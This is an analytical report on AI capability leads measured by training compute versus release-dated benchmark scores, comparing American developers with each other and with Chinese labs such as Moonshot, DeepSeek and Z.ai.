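| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 3.0 | 169 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 4.5 | No record-setting model from June 2025 to June 2026 | – |
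| SpaceXAI | 635,000 (615,000 before Epoch AI revised it) | 8.1 (8.3 before the revision) | No record-setting model from June 2025 to June 2026 | – |

OpenAI had 1.46 times as much compute as Anthropic by the central estimates, which makes about three months:

12 × ln(1.46) ÷ ln(4.5) ≈ 3.0 months

Either company could be ahead, given the uncertainty in the estimates. Anthropic leads by 2.5 months if OpenAI is at the bottom of its 90% interval and Anthropic is at the top, while OpenAI leads by 7.6 months if the positions are reversed. Both extremes are unlikely, but even the narrower range that assumes independent errors includes a tie.

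The two companies' scores were close throughout 2026. Claude Fable 5 took the record from GPT-5.5 Pro in June by less than a point. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 in mid-September, a gap of less than two months, and by October Opus 5.5 had tied with it. In November the top two were Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). The compute estimates are compatible with both an even race and a clear OpenAI lead, so comparing them with the scores is a weak test.

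Which model leads also depends on the skill being tested. In Epoch AI's September scores, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. A single training-compute estimate for each model can't predict both results.

The compute estimates put DeepMind more than two months ahead of Anthropic, but the October scores put it 2.6 months behind, a disagreement of about five months. An overestimate of DeepMind's compute could explain part of the disagreement, since outsiders can only guess how much of Google's compute it uses. But the bottom of DeepMind's interval is only 3.6 months below the central estimate, so errors in compute could explain the whole disagreement only if the estimate for Anthropic is also too low.

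The scores also change as Epoch AI adds benchmark results. Between September 16 and October 23, GPT-6 Astra rose from 166 to 169 and Fable 5.1 from 164 to 166. Three points equal 2.6 months of progress at the frontier's pace, so comparing one company's September score with another's October score could create or remove a lead of that size.

Anthropic may also be getting more out of its R&D compute than it used to, if AI's help with research explains most of the acceleration METR found at the company. METR's interval for that acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). A company that speeds up its research this way can catch up with a rival that has more chips.

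### Meta and SpaceXAI

By the central estimates, Meta's AI division had 84% as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. At OpenAI's rate of compute growth, that would put it only about a month and a half behind Anthropic. Yet Meta set no ECI record in the year to June 2026, while Anthropic and Google each set one and OpenAI set the rest.

Epoch AI may have overestimated the share of Meta's chips that go to AI development, but this can't easily explain the whole difference. Even at the low end of Epoch's interval, 606,000 H100e, Meta's AI division was only about eight months behind OpenAI in compute. Meta also reorganized its AI work in 2025 and spent heavily on new researchers, and a team can receive chips much faster than it can learn to use them well. The lack of a record-setting model also doesn't show how far behind a developer is. Meta could have been close to the frontier all year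 without passing it, or have had a strong model that it didn't release.

SpaceXAI ranks last of the five developers by fleet size, although it had the largest known final training run in 2025. It evidently put an unusually large share of its compute into that run. Its fleet at the end of 2025 is also an unreliable measure of the compute it used in 2026. In May, Anthropic rented Colossus 1, which gave it about 280,000 H100e, or about 45% of SpaceXAI's end-of-December fleet. SpaceX was building fast enough to replace those chips, but the deal still moved compute from the fifth-ranked developer to the third.

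### Gemini 4 Argon

Google's results in 2026 partly support using compute as a guide. By the central estimates, DeepMind had the second-largest fleet, after OpenAI's, but for much of the year its models ranked lower than that. Google offered Gemini 4 Argon to selected users on September 30 and released it publicly on October 13. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) scored it level with GPT-6 Astra on another broad capability index, 23 points above Google's previous model, excluding the smaller Flash models. The firm described Google as "back" among the top three developers, so at least three others had been ahead of DeepMind.

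Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research from automation. The news site Decrypt reported in October that Google credited the model's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment. This is useful evidence because developers seldom attribute a particular score to compute. But "organizational investment" is vague, and outsiders don't know how much each factor contributed.

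Google's explanation had changed somewhat by the end of November. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, reports that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building new models was a major factor in their quality and in the faster pace of releases. The two statements don't necessarily conflict, because the October report covered Argon and Kavukcuoglu spoke after Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. Still, an analyst can't treat the October statement as Google's full account of why the series did well.

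A forecast from August shows how hard it is to predict a release date from a large compute budget. FutureSearch (2026) reported that Google had begun pre-training Gemini 4 in late July, on its largest compute budget ever, and forecast a median release date of June 15, 2027. Argon came out eight months earlier than that date. Google may have trained Argon faster than FutureSearch thought possible, or the July run may have been for a different model in the series.

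Google had plenty of chips that summer, but it was selling so much compute to Anthropic, a competitor, that its chip supply was also a reason for pessimism about DeepMind. SemiAnalysis thought that Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, had probably just won more control over how the company allocates its compute. Kurian has defended selling to Anthropic as a natural consequence of being a platform company. If the cloud business gains a larger share, Google's total compute will become an even worse guide to what DeepMind can train.

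### Choosing a compute figure

| Question | Most suitable figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Could a developer have trained a model of a given size by a given date? | Chips in operation, multiplied by time | The developer may have used them for something else |
| What would it cost to repeat a run with a known recipe? | Final-run compute | Leaves out the experiments that produced the recipe |
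| Which developer is likely to improve faster? | R&D compute | Few companies disclose it |
| How many users or agents can a developer serve? | Measured inference capacity | H100e is a poor substitute |
| Whose released model is best today? | Benchmark scores | Unreleased models are missing |

H100e is a poor measure of how many users a developer can serve because it counts only peak arithmetic speed, and serving also depends on memory and the connections between chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

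R&D compute is the best of these figures for checking a release-based lead. It includes work on unreleased models, it didn't fall when OpenAI moved to a smaller final training run, and it doesn't rise just because a company gains users. So far, analysts can only approximate it for OpenAI and Anthropic. If Anthropic used 60% of its fleet for R&D at the end of 2025 and OpenAI used 50%, OpenAI had 1.22 times as much R&D compute as Anthropic. OpenAI's R&D compute tripled that year. At that growth rate, its lead would be about two months, compared with three months when calculated from the companies' whole fleets.

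## The United States and China measured both ways

On most tests in 2026, Chinese developers are one to eight months behind American ones when the gap is measured by release dates. Estimates based on training compute put the gap at well over a year. Some of that difference comes from how compute is converted into months, and the rest could have several causes.

### What release dates show

According to Epoch AI, American developers have made every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average (range 4 to 14 months). Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. scaling01 put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis' index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems.

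Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot AI published results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the benchmarks tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested cybersecurity. In its *Kimi K3* announcement, Moonshot AI acknowledges that the model trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Some commentators went further. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI".

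The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests Chinese models. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind on benchmarks that CAISI had chosen in advance. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, the model was only about two months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The gap was smaller in cybersecurity, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put it at four to seven months.

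| Chinese model | Test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Benchmarks DeepSeek reported | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI, five fields | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, overall | 6 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | UK AISI, cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis' index | 1.2–1.6 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI | 4.4–5.3 |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Epoch AI, cybersecurity | 6–7 |
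| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | Raschka's comparison with closed models | 3 |

The December figure also gives a rough test of scaling01's forecast that Chinese developers would match Claude Mythos Preview 11 months after its April announcement, with a 90% band starting at 8.7 months. The forecast from Moonshot's own trend was 8.6 months. On Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the closed models of early September, which were at least as good as Mythos Preview. If that also holds on the ECI, Moonshot took at most eight months, which is below the 90% band for China.

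News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% in April, from Stanford's AI Index. In July, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gave Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, called a gap of about 3% the lowest on record. These figures can't all belong to one series, since 6% in June would not be a record low after 2.7% in April.

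The gap between two models' percentage scores also shrinks as they approach a perfect score. Using Epoch AI's estimates of ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope, models with ECI scores of 145 and 150 should be about 25 percentage points apart on the test, while models at 160 and 165 should be 3 percentage points apart. At the frontier's pace of 14 ECI points a year, the 5-point ECI gap is a lead of about four months in both cases.

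### How much compute China has

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Those two companies are fairly small, and the comparison leaves out Moonshot and the much larger Alibaba and ByteDance. But Lin Junyang, an Alibaba researcher, has put the American advantage in compute at 10 to 100 times.

Chip ownership shows a similar gap at the national level. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or roughly 1 million H100 equivalents. Anthropic alone was using about 1.19 million. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 14 times as much as all Chinese companies combined.

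Trends in training compute point the same way. If the trends that Epoch AI found in January 2025 had continued, the gap would have grown from 8.4-fold then to about 18-fold by July 2026. It may have grown less than that, since Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the training-compute gap had grown, though not dramatically, and guessed that the gap in total compute had barely changed.

| Comparison | Ratio | Growth rate used | Lead on raw compute |
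|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic against MiniMax and Z.ai, spending | Over 10 | 5× a year | Over 17 months |
| Lin Junyang's range | 10–100 | 5× a year | 17–34 months |
| Training-compute trends, projected to July 2026 | 18 | 4.8× a year | 22 months |
| Five American owners against all Chinese owners | 14 | 3× a year | 29 months |

### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to date the site's growth. The signs that a building was running were finished construction, moving fans on the cooling towers and, at one building, parked cars. The site had 19,000 H100e in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August 2026. OpenAI probably had a cluster of about 81,000 H100e when it began training GPT-4.5 in mid-2024, which puts Horinger about two years behind.

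Even so, the site was large enough for much bigger training runs than Chinese developers are known to have done. At an assumed utilization of 20%, the first building alone could have performed this many operations in 90 days:

19,000 × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.20 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP

In its comparison of open and closed models, Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. That is a tenth of the Horinger figure. Using 16-bit arithmetic would halve the Horinger figure, but it would still be five times the estimate for Kimi K2.5.

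So the size of China's data centers doesn't explain why its known final runs are so small. One reason may be that Huawei's chips are hard to train on. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that developers find Huawei's software unstable and poorly documented. Many Chinese teams therefore use Huawei chips to run models and save their Nvidia chips for training. China's chips are also spread across dozens of developers, and Horinger's users may include many companies that train no large models.

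### What a count of Chinese chips can miss

Counting only the chips that Chinese companies openly own could miss smuggled chips, rented foreign chips and new domestic ones. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At roughly $40,000 each, $3 billion would buy 75,000 chips, or 75,000 H100e if they were all H100s and about 190,000 H100e if they were all Blackwells. The number smuggled through Malaysia is probably lower, because the price of a server covers more than its chips, but smugglers also use other routes.

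Domestic production is larger. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e, compared with 23 million H100e from Nvidia. Half of Huawei's chips are designed for reading users' prompts and have slower memory than its other chips. Without them, Huawei's output is about 500,000 H100e.

Huawei's supply also depends on foreign parts. Its main shortage is memory, and Epoch AI expects the company to use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

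The compute that Chinese developers rent abroad is the hardest part to estimate. It would have to be about 1 million H100 equivalents to double China's total, which is nearly as much as Anthropic's whole fleet. Spending figures avoid part of this problem, because a company's bill for rented compute includes chips in other countries.

The table shows how far each omission would reduce the American lead, starting from 1 million H100e in China and threefold annual growth.

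| Missing from the count | Size | Reduction in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled through Malaysia | 75,000–190,000 H100e | 1–2 months |
| Huawei's 2026 output | 500,000–880,000 H100e | 4–7 months |
| Rented foreign compute | Unknown; 1 million H100e as an example | 8 months |

Adding the highest figure for all three would triple China's total and cut the American lead from 29 months to about 17. This favors China because it adds Huawei's 2026 chips without adding any American ones. Mistakes in the count therefore can't reduce the compute-based lead to the five months measured from release dates.

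### Comparing the two measures

A tenfold gap in training compute corresponds to a lead of about 17 months on raw compute alone, or about 10 months if efficiency also grows threefold a year. Kimi K3's gap measured by release dates was about 5 months, which leaves roughly 5 months of the 10-month estimate unexplained.

Chinese developers may get more capability from each unit of compute. American developers may hold their models back longer before release. Or benchmarks may make Chinese models look better than they are. With every term in months, the two measures are related as follows:

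release-based lead = effective-compute lead − Chinese efficiency advantage − extra American release lag − benchmark flattery

The effective-compute lead here assumes that both sides are equally efficient. If China were three times as efficient, the lead would shift by about 5 months in its favor, at 15-fold annual growth in effective compute.

### Evidence on Chinese efficiency

If Chinese developers are more efficient, their models should match American models released at the same time that took more compute to train. The best way to test this is to compare models with similar training compute. Alibaba and OpenAI released open-weight models 11 days apart in the summer of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that they took almost the same compute to train.

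| Model | Release | Training compute | ECI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 25, 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 (Likely) | 145.8 (142.3–153.0) |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | August 5, 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 (Confident) | 140.8 (135.3–148.0) |

A five-point difference equals about four months of frontier progress, or a 2.6-fold difference in effective compute. The capability intervals overlap, and the compute estimate for Alibaba's model could be off by a factor of ten. OpenAI may also have kept some of its best methods out of a model it was giving away, in which case the comparison overstates Alibaba's efficiency.

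Comparing Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5 avoids that problem because GPT-5 was a flagship. Kimi K2.5 came out nearly six months later and scored 1.8 points lower, with about an eleventh of the estimated training compute. After adjusting for the later date and lower score, Moonshot comes out about five times as efficient as OpenAI. But the GPT-5 estimate is Speculative and the Kimi estimate is only Likely, so the ratio between them could be off by a factor of about 60. The choice of American model also matters, since Grok 4 scored slightly below Kimi K2.5 and used an estimated 86 times as much compute.

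Efficient training also doesn't mean that a model is efficient to use. scaling01 finds that Kimi K3 reasons less efficiently than American models. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that all of Kimi K3's published benchmarks used maximum effort, typically with many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol use in similar tests. Using the model may therefore take extra compute, which offsets some of what Moonshot saved in training. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, but a price includes the developer's profit margin and is weak evidence about training.

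A developer that caught up by distillation, learning from a rival's outputs, rather than by original research should be closer to that rival in post-training than in pre-training. It should also slow down if it loses access to the best models. Mowshowitz calls Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled" and thinks its post-training is closer to the frontier than its pre-training, but this is a judgment rather than a measurement.

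scaling01 looked for the start of large-scale distillation in the speed of progress. Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis' index since about August to October 2025, even after a correction for scores near the top of the scale. scaling01 doesn't consider this a very good way to date distillation. Catching up may simply be easier than leading, and the comparison covers only the two fastest-improving Chinese companies.

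Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax trained on Claude's outputs rests on more direct evidence, because the company can see how customers use its models. But Anthropic competes with those developers and would benefit from policies that restrict them, so both the accusation and its policy papers on the Chinese lead need caution.

A better test could come if Chinese developers lose access to American models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of a crackdown on distillation. If Chinese progress slowed soon after such a crackdown, that would suggest that distillation had supplied much of the advantage. But if export controls tightened at the same time, the cause would be hard to identify.

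### Evidence on American release lags

If American developers hold models back longer than Chinese developers do, their staff should be using models well before the public can, and the gap in public scores should widen when those models come out. Claude Mythos Preview fits the first prediction, since Anthropic's staff had an early version six weeks before the announcement. A commenter in the forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* used the early date to argue that a gap of under two months was really about six months. That estimate depends on a guess that Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it.

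OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 Pro kept the delay for the American frontier as a whole to about two months, which would explain less than half of the missing five months. It would explain even less if Chinese developers also test their models for a few weeks before release.

The second prediction did come true, though it's weak evidence. In July, scaling01 presumed that OpenAI and Anthropic had finished GPT-6 and Fable 5.1, and predicted that releasing them would end talk of China catching up. In September, Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Kimi K3 at 157.3, so the gap had grown from about five points to nearly nine.

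Any new American record widens the gap until a Chinese developer responds, so the gap would also have grown if OpenAI had finished GPT-6 the day before releasing it. By December, Moonshot had cut the lead to about three months on Raschka's measure. Longer delays before American releases could still mean that the actual lead is larger, since in November OpenAI already had a better base model than any it had released.

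### Evidence on benchmarks

If public benchmarks overstate the abilities of Chinese models, those models should do worse on tests their developers couldn't see or prepare for. The results in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment largely fit this prediction. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, a model rewrites a program in another programming language. In SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, it fixes real software bugs.

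| Benchmark | Public | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public software test and by 36 on the private one, PortBench. But Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 on the public test and trails it by 17 points on PortBench, so sharp drops are not limited to Chinese models. Some of the drop may come from real differences in skill between the two kinds of task.

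The gap is larger in hard mathematics. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that Kimi K3 solved about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, an expert-level test from Epoch AI, while some American models scored close to 90%. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old by then. Kimi K3 ranked first for building the visible parts of websites, in a ranking where people compare models' work directly and vote. Developers can train a model to produce what voters like, but the model can't score well on this kind of ranking by memorizing answers.

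Cybersecurity tests show the same unevenness. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The Chrome test is public, so secret questions can't explain the result.

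These results don't show that the ECI overstates the models' abilities to the same degree. It includes FrontierMath and other tests that developers didn't select, so it already reflects some of the models' weaker performance on such tests. However, Epoch AI cautions that open-weight developers may optimize more aggressively for benchmarks, which would make their measured gap too small.

Benchmarks could be making the gap look anywhere from one to four months smaller than it is. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind. Epoch AI's gap for open-weight models in early 2026 was four months, or six months under a stricter rule for ties. The average gap of eight ECI points equals nearly seven months at the frontier's usual pace.

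### Why the disagreement can't measure the release lag

Subtracting the release-based lead from the compute-based lead gives the combined effect of efficiency, release lags and benchmarks, but not how much each contributes. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, all the combinations below give a release-based lead of about five months.

| Compute ratio | Chinese efficiency advantage | Extra American release lag | Benchmark flattery | True lead |
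|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2× | None | None | 5 months |
| 10 | None | 5 months | None | 10 months |
| 10 | None | None | 5 months | 10 months |
| 30 | 3× | 2 months | 3 months | 10 months |

The true lead could be five months or ten, and the extra lag could be anything from zero to five months. Even the sign of the extra lag is uncertain. Comparing DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o1 suggested that DeepSeek was about seven times as efficient. If Chinese developers in general were that efficient, a tenfold compute gap would give a lead of less than two months. The observed five months would then mean that Chinese developers hold their models longer before release, or that benchmarks make American models look better than they are.

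The 30-fold combination fits the separate pieces of evidence best. A threefold efficiency advantage, two months of extra lag and three months of flattery are each plausible, but together they add up to 10 months, twice what a tenfold compute gap leaves unexplained. A 30-fold gap leaves enough unexplained to fit all three, and is within Lin Junyang's range. This is only a consistency check, because changing the efficiency figure from three to six would take another three months off the true lead.

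An analyst can narrow the possibilities by measuring the terms separately. Held-out tests reduce the uncertainty about benchmarks, and knowing when developers finished their models would settle the release lags. Any remaining disagreement would depend on the compute ratio and relative efficiency. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lead already corrects for much of the benchmark problem. If American developers took two months longer than DeepSeek to release a finished model, the lead would be about ten months. A tenfold compute gap would also imply a lead of about ten months if both sides are equally efficient.

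### The case for compute as the real lead

People who regard compute as the real lead can point out that no Chinese model has taken the overall record since 2023, despite repeated claims of greater efficiency. Epoch AI argues that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. The leader can also limit distillation by withholding its best models. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, has suggested that the gap may be widening.

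Compute also matters after a model is finished, because if two countries have equally good models, the one that can run many more copies at higher speed is stronger. scaling01 considers this one reason that the ECI understates the American lead. A country with more compute can also use more AI agents for research, so a constant tenfold advantage in chips could produce a growing advantage in models.

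Huawei is unlikely to close the hardware gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. China could still gain compute if it rented some or if the United States relaxed its export controls.

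### The case that efficiency has made compute a poor guide

The opposing case is that compute has predicted Chinese progress badly. Epoch AI's January 2025 trends implied that Chinese developers would take about two years to reach the training compute then in use elsewhere, but they matched the resulting capability much sooner. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scores 142.7 in Epoch AI's list of record-holders. Alibaba passed that score seven months later, in July 2025, with Qwen3-235B Thinking. Training that model took 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the estimate for the original GPT-4.

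Chinese developers have also kept pace since then. scaling01 estimated that Moonshot was gaining 13.8 ECI points a year and Z.ai 16.2, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI, which had far more compute. Anthropic was improving faster than all three, at 18.1 points a year even excluding Mythos Preview. Test results are a better guide than chip counts for a buyer or government that wants to know what Chinese models can do today.

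This record shows that a tenfold compute gap can persist for years without becoming a 17-month gap in released models. It doesn't show that compute is unimportant, since Chinese developers may have kept up partly by learning from American companies' models, and both sides gained from new reasoning methods. If American compute keeps growing faster and access to American models tightens, the compute view predicts that the American lead on held-out tests will widen, while the efficiency view predicts that Chinese developers will stay within several months.
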